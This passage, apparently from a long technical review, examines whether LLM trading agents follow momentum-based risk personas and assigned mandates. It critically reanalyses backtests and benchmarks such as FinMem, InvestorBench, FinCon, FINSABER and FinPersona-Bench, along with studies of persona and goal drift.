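| Yes | Yes | No | The model can do each step but loses track of the rule when it also has to trade |
| Yes | No | No | The model does not act on the role |
| No | Yes | No | The model misreads the condition or chooses the wrong role |
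| Yes | No | Yes | The rule draws attention to momentum, and the model trades on that instead of the role |

The case in the second row is a real possibility, given how much compliance fell in Mittal's experiment when the models had other work to do. An experimenter could check for it by asking the agent to name its role in the same reply as its order. But naming the role may make the model more likely to act on it, so the test should include runs with and without this request.

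Because models answer partly at random, each version needs many runs. Suppose the agent can only buy or hold, and buys at the rates in the earlier example: 70% and 40% with the rule, 60% and 55% without it. With 100 runs of each of the four prompts, the 95% margin of error on the 25-point effect is about 19 points. Wang and Saxena base each rate they report by price change, headline and position on nine answers. With nine runs per prompt, the margin would be about 63 points, too wide to distinguish the effect from chance. The test also needs several market records, since 400 runs on one day of Tesla trading are little evidence about other stocks and other news.

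The experimenter should save the exact prompt that reaches the model. Wang and Saxena inspected FinMem's published code and found that its risk-averse mode is inactive. Anyone who tested that code unchanged would find no switch to caution, even if the model follows instructions well.

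## Backtests of trading agents with switching roles

A backtest gives an agent past prices and news one day at a time and adds up what its orders would have earned. FinMem, InvestorBench and a successor called FinCon report backtests, but none compares prompts that differ only in whether momentum is positive or negative. FinMem comes closest to a controlled test because it runs the same agent with the switching role and with each of the two fixed roles.

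### FinMem on a falling stock

Yu and colleagues had the agent, running on GPT-4-Turbo, study Tesla's news and prices from 14 March to 15 June 2022, then trade the stock from 16 June to 28 December. They say their results are averages of five runs. In the table, maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

| Setting | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Daily volatility |
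|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive | 54.7% | 2.50 | 12.6% | 2.60% |
| Risk-seeking | −19.4% | −0.79 | 45.0% | 2.92% |
| Risk-averse | −12.5% | −1.58 | 16.0% | 0.94% |
| Holding the stock | −66.9% | −2.08 | 67.3% | 3.81% |

The returns are sums of daily logarithmic returns, which differ from ordinary percentages when they are large. An investor who held Tesla had a sum of −66.9%, which is a loss of 49%, because e^(−0.669) is about 0.51. A sum of +54.7% would turn $100 into about $173 if the agent had taken only long positions. The formula slightly overstates a short seller's logarithmic return. The error is about 0.16 percentage points on a day when the stock moves 4% in either direction, or roughly 5 points over thirty such days.

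The volatility column above uses the row that the paper labels "annualized", which seems to hold the daily figures. In the paper's comparison of roles, the self-adaptive agent has a "daily" volatility of 2.74% and an "annualized" one of 2.60%, although an annualized figure should be about 16 times the daily one. A separate comparison of models lists the same result with a daily volatility of 2.60% and an annualized one of 41.2%. The Sharpe ratios also support this reading, since dividing each cumulative return by 134 trading days and by the volatility in the "annualized" row, then multiplying by the square root of 252, gives all four printed ratios.

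Such a close match is odd if the figures are averages of five runs, because the average of five ratios rarely equals the ratio of the averages. The table probably describes either one run or a single series made by averaging the five, so it doesn't show how much the runs differed.

With the labels corrected, the fixed roles appear to have greatly changed the agent's trading. The risk-averse agent had less than a third of the risk-seeking agent's volatility. If a hold earns nothing, and if the figures come from single runs in which the market was about as volatile on days with a position as on other days, the risk-averse agent had a position on only about 6% of days, compared with 47% for the self-adaptive agent and 58% for the risk-seeking one. Yu and colleagues also report that the risk-averse agent often chose to hold. Wang and Saxena found the risk-averse mode inactive in FinMem's published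 code, so these results may come from a different version.

It is harder to tell whether the self-adaptive agent switched. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly would trade like the risk-seeking agent after a rise and like the risk-averse agent after a fall. Both lost money over the whole period. Unless the risk-averse agent made money after falls, a combination of the two could earn 54.7% only if the risk-seeking agent earned at least 55 points on the days after a rise and lost at least 74 on the other days. That could happen, and comparing the three agents' daily orders would show whether the self-adaptive agent switched, but the paper reports only totals. Even with the daily orders, the match would be imperfect, since each agent builds up its own memories.

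The self-adaptive agent's volatility lies between that of the other two agents, as expected if it switched between their roles, but also if it blended the two roles every day. Blending would fit the report that this agent weighed good and bad news together, while the risk-seeking agent disregarded bad news.

It is also unclear whether caution produced the profit. An agent that stays out of a falling market earns nothing, so to earn 54.7% on a stock that lost half its value, this agent had to time its purchases very well or sell short. A well-timed short sale is a good trade in such a market, but it isn't cautious. Yu and colleagues report that the agent bought less often and chose hold and sell more often after mid-October, when the decline steepened.

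### Other settings and choosing the winner

Returns from the self-adaptive role varied widely between models tested over the same dates. GPT-4 earned 62.6%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 16.2% and the older davinci-003 1.6%, while Llama-2-70B lost 52.7%. The best and worst models differed by 115 percentage points, compared with 74 for the best and worst roles. Yu and colleagues attribute part of Llama's poor result to its shorter context window, which forced them to simplify its prompts. The persona's apparent benefit therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on how much of the prompt the model can process.

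Another of their tests, which changed how many memories the agent retrieves from each layer but not its role, gives an idea of the noise. The agent earned 52.1% with one memory per layer, 29.4% with three, 54.7% with five and 79.4% with ten. It is hard to see why three memories should be much worse than one or five, so chance may account for differences of 20 points or more. The gap between the self-adaptive role and the fixed ones is still much larger than that.

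FinMem's main comparison covers five stocks from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023, and the agent earned more than buying and holding on all five. But Yu and colleagues ran all three risk settings and reported whichever had the highest return in the test period. A trader can't do this, because nobody knows the best setting until the period is over. Suppose the three settings are equally good and their returns on a stock vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of the three will then beat their true average by about 17 points on average.

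The self-adaptive setting did best on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Coinbase, and the risk-seeking one did best on Microsoft. If each setting had an equal chance on each stock, a setting named in advance would do best on at least four of the five about 4.5% of the time. The result is weaker evidence for switching than this suggests, because the five stocks traded in the same six months and partly moved together, so they amount to fewer than five separate tests. The period also overlaps the earlier Tesla comparison by almost three months. A fairer method would choose the setting using data from one period and report its return in a later one.

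### InvestorBench without a control

InvestorBench tested 13 models on seven stocks from October 2020 to early May 2021. It also tested most of the models on two cryptocurrencies and a fund over other periods. In the version published at the ACL conference in 2025, Li and colleagues gave every agent the switching persona. Without agents that had a fixed role or no role for comparison, their results can be used to rank models but not to measure the persona's effect.

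The agent earned more than holding the stock in 37 of the 91 combinations of model and stock, which does not suggest a large benefit. All seven stocks rose over the period, so holding was hard to beat, and an agent that followed its instructions would miss some of the rise whenever momentum turned negative.

The agents based on Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen2.5-7B had exactly the same maximum drawdown as an investor who held Tesla, 37.975%, so they must have been fully or almost fully invested throughout that fall. A 38% fall almost certainly lasts longer than three days, so the rule would have assigned the risk-averse role for much of it. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B likewise matched the 19.119% drawdown from holding Apple. These models may not have followed the rule, or they may have treated "hold" as the cautious order even though they already owned the stock. Either way, the risk-averse role did not protect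 the portfolio when it was supposed to.

Li and colleagues also tested four of the models in two falling markets. The first test used Tesla stock from April to mid-October 2022. The second ran from late September 2022 to the start of January 2023 and appears to use Tesla as well, although a caption calls it a multi-asset task.

| Agent | Return, April to October | Volatility | Return, September to January | Volatility |
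|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 20.9% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −27.6% | 38.7% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −32.7% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −37.6% | 45.4% | −39.4% | 51.7% |
| Holding the stock | −56.7% | 53.9% | −96.2% | 60.6% |

(The returns are again sums of logarithmic returns. The volatilities in the ACL version are about 31% lower than those in Li and colleagues' preprint for the same returns, apparently because they are scaled to 120 trading days a year and not 252. This doesn't affect comparisons within a column.)

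In the first period, GPT-4's agent had only 39% of the stock's volatility, as expected of a risk-averse investor. In the second, its volatility was about the same as the stock's, so it must have held a position nearly every day. Much of that position was presumably short, since the agent gained 61% while the stock fell steeply. Momentum must have been negative on many days in both periods, so the same model with the same rule was cautious in one decline and fully exposed in the other. Ranking the two results by return would wrongly suggest that the agent followed its instructions better in the second period.

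A third test covered a rising market, from May to early July 2023. Buying and holding returned 52.0%, while the four agents returned between 17.6% and 43.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to occasional neutral or negative news. The switching rule could also have caused some of it, and only a control without the rule could separate the two effects.

In one example from the main test, on 5 March 2021, the agent's stored news about Tesla was mostly neutral or positive while the price was falling sharply. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 and o1 sold consistently across repeated runs, drawing on past momentum and their own earlier reflections, while Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-67B were inconsistent. Selling a share one owns fits the risk-averse role, but a model that followed only the prompt's explanation of momentum would also sell.

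### FinCon's objection and its risk alert

Several of FinMem's creators soon criticized its approach to risk. In *FINCON* (2024), Yu, Yao and colleagues objected that basing an agent's risk preference on short-term market fluctuations fails to control its long-term exposure to risk. They recommended established risk measures from quantitative finance. InvestorBench, which has many of the same authors, nevertheless kept the switching persona.

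The objection makes sense, because an agent can't tell from a three-day gain of 2% how much it could lose if the market turned, yet the rule removes all caution after such a gain. FinCon replaces the three-day return with conditional value at risk, which is the average result on a portfolio's worst days, and uses the worst 1% of daily profits and losses.

Suppose an agent has traded for 200 days, and the worst 1% are two days with losses of 6% and 4%. Its conditional value at risk is −5%. If it now loses 8% in a day, the two worst days are −8% and −6%, and the measure drops to −7%. This drop triggers an alert, and the manager agent, which makes FinCon's trading decisions, takes a risk-averse stance for that day's trades. A loss of 3% would not change the measure or trigger an alert.

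The alert should therefore be rare. Once the agent has a long record, a new day falls among the worst 1% about once in a hundred days, whereas the sign of three-day momentum changes on roughly one day in four, so the alert leads to much less trading. But an agent that lost a steady 0.5% a day would never set off the alert once its record contained worse days. Under FinMem's rule, the same losses would trigger an instruction to be cautious within three days. An alert based on the worst single days is also a kind of short-term signal, so it only partly addresses the objection about long-term exposure.

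Software detects the drop, so FinCon's model only has to act on the role, though "risk-averse" again doesn't specify what position to take. When FinCon manages several stocks, the model decides only whether to buy, sell or hold each one, and an optimization program sets the size of each position.

Yu and colleagues tested FinCon with and without the alert from October 2022 to June 2023.

| Task | Alert | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
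|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | With | 25.1% | 1.05 | 17.5% |
| Google | Without | −1.5% | −0.01 | 27.1% |
| NIO | With | 17.5% | 0.34 | 40.6% |
| NIO | Without | −52.9% | −1.00 | 70.2% |
| Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer | With | 113.8% | 3.27 | 16.2% |
| Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer | Without | 14.7% | 1.14 | 17.5% |

The alert improved every figure for a rising stock, a falling stock and a mixed portfolio. But the gains are suspiciously large, because the alert should make the agent cautious on only a few of about 170 trading days. That could hardly add 99 points to the portfolio's return, particularly when the drawdown barely changed.

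The printed algorithms suggest another explanation. They make the manager reflect on its decisions after any losing day as well as after a drop in conditional value at risk, including during training. If the researchers removed this whole mechanism, the agent without the alert also lost many chances to revise its beliefs about the market. Luck may also account for some of the difference, since there were only three tasks.

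The comparison also doesn't test the original objection, because neither version of FinCon uses the three-day rule. The table therefore cannot show that conditional value at risk is a better trigger than recent returns. In a separate comparison, FinCon earned more than FinMem on all eight stocks, but it also had seven kinds of analyst agent, recordings of company earnings calls and prompts revised over several rounds of training. Testing the trigger would require keeping all of these the same and changing only the trigger.

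### FinMem on other dates and stocks

That comparison retested FinMem, again with GPT-4-Turbo, on eight stocks from 5 October 2022 to 10 June 2023. FinMem did better than simply holding the stock for Tesla, NIO and Coinbase, and worse for the other five. Its return on Microsoft fell from 23.3% in the original test to −22.0%, and its return on Netflix fell from 36.4% to −10.3%, although the new test started only a day earlier and ended two months later.

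In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue from these reversals that short tests of trading agents are unstable. The reversals may have causes besides the two extra months, since the FinCon team also made the model's output less random and the original figures came from the best of three risk settings.

Li and colleagues built a testing framework, FINSABER, and reran FinMem on its original dates with two newer models. They charged a standard broker's commission and let the agent own stocks but not sell them short.

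| Stock | Original FinMem result | Rerun with GPT-4o | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Holding the stock, in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% | 21.2% |

The reruns use ordinary compounded returns, so the first column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, every rerun had a lower return than the original. The ban on short sales may explain much of the drop on Tesla, which would support the suspicion that FinMem's best result came from shorting the stock.

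FINSABER then tested FinMem on data from 2004 to 2024. On Tesla, from the earliest available date, FinMem returned 42.2% a year, compared with 37.8% for holding the stock, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Netflix it returned 12.6% a year, compared with 23.9% for holding. Li and colleagues note that researchers tend to pick famous stocks like these because the companies succeeded, which inflates the returns of any strategy that buys them. So they also drew five random members of the S&P 500 for each year, including companies that later left the stock exchange. Over the resulting 91 stocks, FinMem lost 0.1% a year, while holding gained 6.7%. GPT-4o may even have had an advantage in these tests, since its training data could include news about what happened next.

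FINSABER's breakdown by market conditions bears most directly on switching roles. FINSABER defines a bull year as one in which the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, and a bear year as one in which it lost at least 20%. FinMem's average Sharpe ratio was −0.19 in bull years and −0.97 in bear years, compared with 0.61 and −0.28 for holding. Li and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall, which is the opposite of what a momentum persona should produce.

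The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but a lag in bull years doesn't show that an agent disobeyed the rule. In a market that gains 25% in a year with 15% volatility, three-day momentum is negative on about 44% of days. An agent that followed the rule would spend those days in the risk-averse role and miss part of the rise.

The second half is weaker. Between 2004 and 2023 the S&P 500 lost 20% or more in only one calendar year, 2008, so the results for bear years probably reflect a single crisis. The Sharpe ratio is also a poor measure of aggression when returns are negative. In FinMem's own Tesla test, the risk-averse agent lost less than the risk-seeking one and had far lower volatility, but its Sharpe ratio was twice as bad. This is because dividing a small loss by a very small volatility gives a large negative number. An agent's average position in falling markets would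 be a better measure.

Other figures from FINSABER suggest that FinMem's exposure was low overall. When the framework picked stocks that had recently risen, FinMem's beta was 0.52, meaning that its returns moved by about half as much as the market's. For stocks with low volatility, its beta was 0.20. Relative to its trading results, FinMem also paid five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent, another language-model agent. Frequent changes of role would raise trading costs, but so would inconsistent orders from the model.

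FinMem may not have switched roles in these tests. The results include only one version of FinMem per model, so they don't compare the three risk settings. If Li and colleagues used the published code, in which the risk-averse mode is inactive, the agent never received an effective instruction to be cautious. The long backtests are therefore good evidence against FinMem's reported profits but much weaker evidence about conditional personas.

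### Position limits in code

If a developer cannot rely on the model to reduce its position, software can do it instead. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a system for testing trading agents. TradeArena passes every decision through a "risk gate" before it reaches the simulated market. The gate can block a trade or reduce a position that exceeds a set maximum.

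The main comparison runs the same agent with the gate on and off, using three artificial assets, 120 decision periods and realistic trading costs. Xue repeats it with 30 random seeds and varies the limit from strict to loose. However, the agent is a fixed program that trades on momentum and news signals, and no language model makes its decisions. The comparison can therefore show how a limit changes the results of a given strategy, but not whether a language model needs the limit or how it would respond to it.

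In the experiments with language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the gate stays in place and the models receive true reports of what it did, placebo reports or no reports. True reports made some models' decisions better calibrated and raised the returns of others. In some cases, though, a model with placebo reports or none had the higher return over a short period. Xue also finds that placebo reports, and false reports of severe risk, can make models too conservative. This is a reason to have code check the condition before it is stated in the prompt.

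Limits on single stocks may not prevent risks that arise from a combination of stocks. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each divided a portfolio among 51 stocks every hour for 40 trading hours. Xue reports a case in which a model gave large weights to stocks that move closely together and justified each one separately. If two stocks rise and fall almost in step, holding 20% in each is close to holding 40% in one, even though both positions are within a 20% limit. To prevent this, the developer would also have to limit the combined weight of such stocks.

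TradeArena records both the position a model requests and the position the gate allows. An experimenter who adds a momentum persona would need both to separate the persona's effect from the gate's. Suppose an agent requests 70% of its portfolio in stock whichever role applies, and the gate cuts this to 20% after a fall. The backtest would show the returns of an agent that followed its instructions perfectly, although the persona had changed nothing.

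## Long market simulations

Two simulations from 2026 evaluate agents mainly on their conduct rather than their returns. FinPersona-Bench gives an agent one fixed attitude to risk and records whether its portfolio fits that attitude over 200 trading days. The other experiment gives agents traits that should make them change their trading style and records whether they do.

### A market with a known true value

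FinPersona-Bench simulates a market with a single asset. The agent sees the asset's price but not its fundamental value, which the software generates separately. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent that bought during a boom made a mistake, which is hard to prove in a real market because nobody knows the true value.

The researchers built three kinds of market. In the flat market, the price stays close to the value and there is no trend to trade on. In the crash, the value declines for 80 days, the price then drops to about 8% below the value for 60 days, and the market settles in the last 60. In the bubble, which they call a bull trap, the price follows a rising value for 80 days and then climbs further and further above it.

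The agent has indirect information about the asset's value because it sees the ratio of price to earnings, and the software sets earnings at one-fifteenth of the value. A ratio of 15 therefore means that the asset is fairly priced. During one crash, GPT-4o bought because it judged the asset too cheap at a ratio of 13.6, and the price was in fact about 9% below the value.

The researchers tested 18 models, from small open ones such as Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played three investors, who had long personality descriptions taken from the Myers-Briggs types and a mandate, meaning a standing instruction about how much risk to take. The aggressive investor sought growth, the cautious one protected its capital, and the balanced one trusted a long-term system. Every day the agent chose to buy, sell or hold, decided how much of its available capital to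 use, and gave a reason. The researchers ran every combination on five random versions of each market.

### The adherence score

To measure adherence in the flat market, the researchers set the target share of cash in the portfolio at 20% for the aggressive investor, 50% for the balanced one and 100% for the cautious one. The score is the distance between the agent's cash share and its target, so zero is perfect. An agent with $4,000 in cash and $6,000 in the asset has a cash share of 40%, so it scores 0.2 if it is supposed to be aggressive, 0.1 if balanced and 0.6 if cautious.

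The personality prompts, as printed, do not include these targets. The cautious investor's prompt recommends index funds, bonds and companies that have survived recessions, none of which exist in a market with one asset. A model that put half its money into the asset and kept the rest in cash would be 0.5 away from its target without clearly having disobeyed its prompt.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the personality with two sentences that contained the cash target and a bare statement of risk attitude, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the cautious version, all three models scored exactly zero in every flat market, meaning they held only cash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 0.903 with the long cautious personality, keeping only about 10% of its portfolio in cash. Holding only cash is an easy instruction to follow because the agent never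 has to trade, but the contrast still supports replacing a described attitude with a number, as the tests of working agents also suggested.

### Static and re-grounded agents

The main comparison is between two versions of each agent. The static agent receives its role at the start. The re-grounded agent also receives a short reminder of its mandate every day, directly after the market data. The table gives averages over all models and roles.

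| Market | Measure | Static | Re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Distance from cash target | 0.391 | 0.342 |
| Flat | Share in cash | 35.6% | 49.4% |
| Crash | Maximum drawdown | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Rationality score (higher is better) | 85.9 | 78.4 |
| Bubble | Return | 38.9% | 42.6% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in returns. Re-grounding helped somewhat in flat markets and crashes, but it made agents less rational in the bubble.

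The averages combine opposite effects. In flat markets, the reminder moved the cautious agent closer to its target in 17 of the 18 models and the aggressive agent further from its target in 16. It moved the balanced agent closer in 11. The researchers found the same split when they described the investors with the Big Five personality traits instead of Myers-Briggs types, though they tried this on only three models.

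They explain the harm to aggressive agents as overactivity, because an agent that is repeatedly told to be decisive will trade even when there is no reason to. But the size of the scores suggests that the measure is part of the problem. An aggressive agent with no cash is only 0.2 from its target of 20% cash. With reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.300 in this role, so on some days it must have held about half its portfolio or more in cash. The reminder read: "If the trend is up, BUY. If the trend breaks, SELL." An agent that obeyed this in a market without lasting trends would keep moving in and out, and many of its sales would count as failures to be aggressive. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from the agent following the reminder.

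One of the researchers' examples from a crash has the same problem. GPT-4o-mini, in the aggressive role, sold because the trend was down and wrote that it had to "decisively exit". The researchers classify this as an inversion of the mandate, although the reminder includes an instruction to sell when the trend breaks.

Their explanation of the bubble result is also doubtful. They attribute the lower rationality to a conservative mandate that stops agents from buying an undervalued asset. But the bubble is designed so that the price is close to the asset's value at first and above it afterwards, which leaves little undervaluation. The aggressive reminder, with its instruction to buy in a rising trend, seems a more likely cause.

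The researchers tested whether any extra text would have the same effect as a reminder by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a placebo notice of about the same length in the same place. The notice said, among other things, that past performance does not guarantee future results.

| Role in the flat market | Static | Placebo | Re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |
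| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |

The placebo made adherence slightly worse in every role, while the real reminder had much larger effects in the two extreme roles. The reminder's content therefore matters, at least for this model in this market.

The placebo test can't show whether the reminder revived an instruction that had weakened or added a stronger one. In the printed prompts, the reminder is a separate and much blunter text than the opening description, and phrases such as "CHASE THE BIG WINS" appear only in the reminder. The researchers say elsewhere that the static agent received the mandate at the start, so the printed prompts may be incomplete. A cleaner test would repeat the original description word for word.

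The static column also suggests that the roles had little effect on this model. The cautious agent held about 10% in cash. If the balanced agent stayed below its target throughout, it held about 9%. In that case, the two portfolios were almost the same, though they were supposed to differ by 50 percentage points.

### Differences between models

The next table shows how much re-grounding improved each measure, as a percentage of the static agent's result. Negative figures mean re-grounding made the result worse.

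| Model | Crash: drawdown | Flat: adherence | Bubble: rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +66.0 | +7.6 | −10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +38.3 | −0.5 | −6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +21.6 | +11.6 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +19.5 | +40.5 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +11.3 | +35.1 | −8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.3 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | +5.1 | +37.8 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −9.7 | +3.0 | −9.0 |
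| GPT-4o-mini | −11.3 | +22.1 | −21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −28.3 | +28.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −59.1 | −5.4 | −28.8 |

Re-grounding improved adherence in 15 of the 18 models, reduced the drawdown in 12 and raised rationality in only three (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Those three improved on every measure, while Qwen2.5-7B got worse on all of them.

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that more capable Claude models resist crashes better without reminders. Haiku has by far the largest gap, but the gap for Opus is more than four times that for Sonnet, the less capable of the two. Size does not reliably predict the results for the OpenAI models either. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini all did worse in crashes with reminders, and GPT-5-mini did slightly better.

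Reminders changed the small models' explanations more reliably than their results. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize each role from the reasons agents gave in the first five days. In crashes, reminders raised the average probability the classifier assigned to the correct role from 77% to 98% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Both models used the vocabulary of their roles more consistently, but they also lost more money.

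### Whether the mandate decays

The researchers call the problem "mandate salience decay," meaning that the mandate loses influence as the agent accumulates market history. Their main evidence comes from the crash, where the gap in drawdown between static and re-grounded agents grew 4.4-fold between the first 50 days and the last 50. They argue that a fixed difference in risk tolerance would have produced a constant gap.

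The mandate can "decay" only if the agent has a growing history that weakens the mandate's influence, and it is unclear whether the agents had one. The researchers describe the static agent as stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over between decisions. Each day it receives the current price, moving averages, news sentiment and similar figures, with no transcript of earlier days. But the researchers also write that the agent received its system prompt only once, at the start of the session, which sounds like one long conversation. If the agent was stateless and the software sent the prompt again every day, the mandate was as close to the decision on day 200 as on day 1. If the software did not send it again, the stateless agent would have lost the mandate all at once on day 2 rather than gradually.

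Even a stateless agent's portfolio, however, carries forward the effects of its past decisions. Suppose two agents start with all their money in cash and the price of the asset never changes. Every day for 200 days, one spends 1% of its remaining cash on the asset and the other spends 0.5%, and neither ever sells.

| Days | Average cash, spending 1% a day | Average cash, spending 0.5% a day | Gap in percentage points |
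|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 78% | 88% | 10 |
| 51–100 | 47% | 69% | 21 |
| 101–150 | 29% | 53% | 25 |
| 151–200 | 17% | 42% | 24 |

Both agents move steadily further from a target of 100% cash, and the gap between them more than doubles. The first agent is exactly as cautious on the last day as on the first, but an observer could easily conclude that it was following its mandate less closely over time.

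The same habit could produce another of the benchmark's patterns. In flat markets, the static agents' average distance from their targets was stable for 100 days and then rose. If every agent spent 1% of its remaining cash each day, whatever its role, the average distance from the three targets would be 0.36, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.39 in the four periods. The average rises late because, as their cash falls, the agents first pass the aggressive and balanced targets and then move further away from them.

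Drawdown is an even weaker basis for the 4.4-fold figure. If one agent has 80% of its money in the asset, another has 60%, and neither trades, a 5% fall in the price leaves them with losses of 4% and 3%, a gap of one percentage point. With a 22% fall, the losses are 17.6% and 13.2%, a gap of 4.4 points. So a fixed difference in holdings can produce the whole increase. The market's timetable adds to this effect because the panic does not begin until day 81.

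A higher drawdown mostly means that the agent had more money in the asset when the price fell. It does not indicate panic selling, which the researchers say this test detects. If the price falls from $100 to $75, an investor who panics and sells at $90 loses 10%, while one who calmly holds loses 25%.

A constant habit explains several of the benchmark's other results at least as well as the agent gradually forgetting its instruction. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 800 days instead of 200. In the cautious role, its distance from the target was 0.988 without reminders and 0.947 with them. Even when it was reminded every day to "Protect the principal", the agent held an average of 95% of its money in the asset, which forgetting cannot explain. The gap between the runs with and without reminders was also smaller than over 200 days (0.041 instead of 0.173), although the researchers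 say that the decay continues to compound. Only the aggressive role showed a larger gap over the longer period.

They also varied how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the reminder. In the aggressive role, their classifier gave the correct role an average probability of 50% without reminders, 59% with one every five days and 94% with one every day. An instruction that fades over months should weaken very little in five days, so the daily reminder seems to have worked mainly as a new instruction. In the cautious role, a reminder every five days had more than half the effect of a daily one. These figures come from three runs per setting and describe the agents' language, which did not correspond to their adherence.

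Decay is still possible, but the benchmark cannot separate it from the growing effects of a portfolio. A simple check would be to give a new copy of the agent the portfolio and market data from day 150. If the new copy followed its mandate more closely than the old one, the accumulated history would be the cause.

### Agents with a real history

Roles weaken in some long conversations. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, and the whole conversation stayed in the model's context. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 without seeing the role description. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

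Repeating the full description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, compared with 22% to 27% for a two-sentence reminder. The effect was short-lived. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose slightly across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one. More specific corrections slowed the decline by 87%. A separate model wrote them by comparing the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and giving instructions about the differences. For a trading agent, a comparable instruction might be that the mandate calls for 80% in cash and the portfolio has 30%.

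Drift doesn't always increase as a session gets longer, though. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of long programming sessions and asked models the same unrelated questions at each one. Many models had already departed from their usual cautious assistant manner at the first snapshot, and the change often grew no larger afterwards. The models were departing from a default manner, not an assigned role, but the result shows why a difference between a new agent and an old one doesn't establish gradual decay.

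Trading experiments with an accumulating history suggest that imitation of past actions may be another cause. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models from 2024 manage a fund whose goal was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. In some runs the agent pursued one goal for a while and then had to return to the other. The longer agents had spent away from the goal, the more they failed to return to it.

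To test whether distance from the system prompt alone caused the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless token. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, and the agents failed more often as the number of nonsense replies increased. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

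Newer models keep to their assigned goal more reliably. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, with messages from stakeholders pressing them to care about emissions, all the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted. Thirty steps is far fewer than 200, but each step here involves several messages and tool calls. So an agent can keep trading without drifting from a clearly stated goal.

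### Traits that should change a trading style

A momentum rule requires an agent to keep a role and also to leave it at the right moment. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could switch between technical trading, which is based on patterns in prices and volumes, and fundamental trading, which is based on companies' debts and cash flows.

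The simulation used real data on five large American companies, including Microsoft and Caterpillar, over the 253 trading days of 2024. The agents' trades did not affect prices. Every ten trading days each agent reviewed its results and decided whether to change style. It learned how much profit the other style would have made and how many agents were using each style.

Li and colleagues gave the agents four traits that theories of investor behaviour link to switching:

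- Loss aversion, a central idea of prospect theory, should keep an agent in its current style after a bad period.
- Herding should make it join the more popular style.
- Sensitivity to relative performance should make it change when the other style has earned more.
- Sensitivity to mispricing should move it towards the fundamental style when prices depart from what companies are worth.

Each trait had a strong and a weak version. Combining these in every way with the two starting styles gave 2⁵ = 32 agents, so for each trait 16 agents had the strong version and 16 had the weak one. The researchers ran the simulation with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-72B, which are older or smaller than today's best models.

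For each trait, the researchers scored how well each agent's decisions fitted the theory, then compared the two groups with a Mann-Whitney test. The test pairs each of the 16 agents with the strong trait with each of the 16 with the weak one, which makes 256 pairs, and counts how often the agent with the strong trait has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the trait makes no difference, the expected count is 128. For loss aversion in GPT-4o-mini, the count was 214, or 84% of the pairs. If the trait had no effect, a count at least that high would occur about three times in 10,000. The table gives this probability, the p-value, for every model and trait.

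| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Herding | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Relative performance | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mispricing | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

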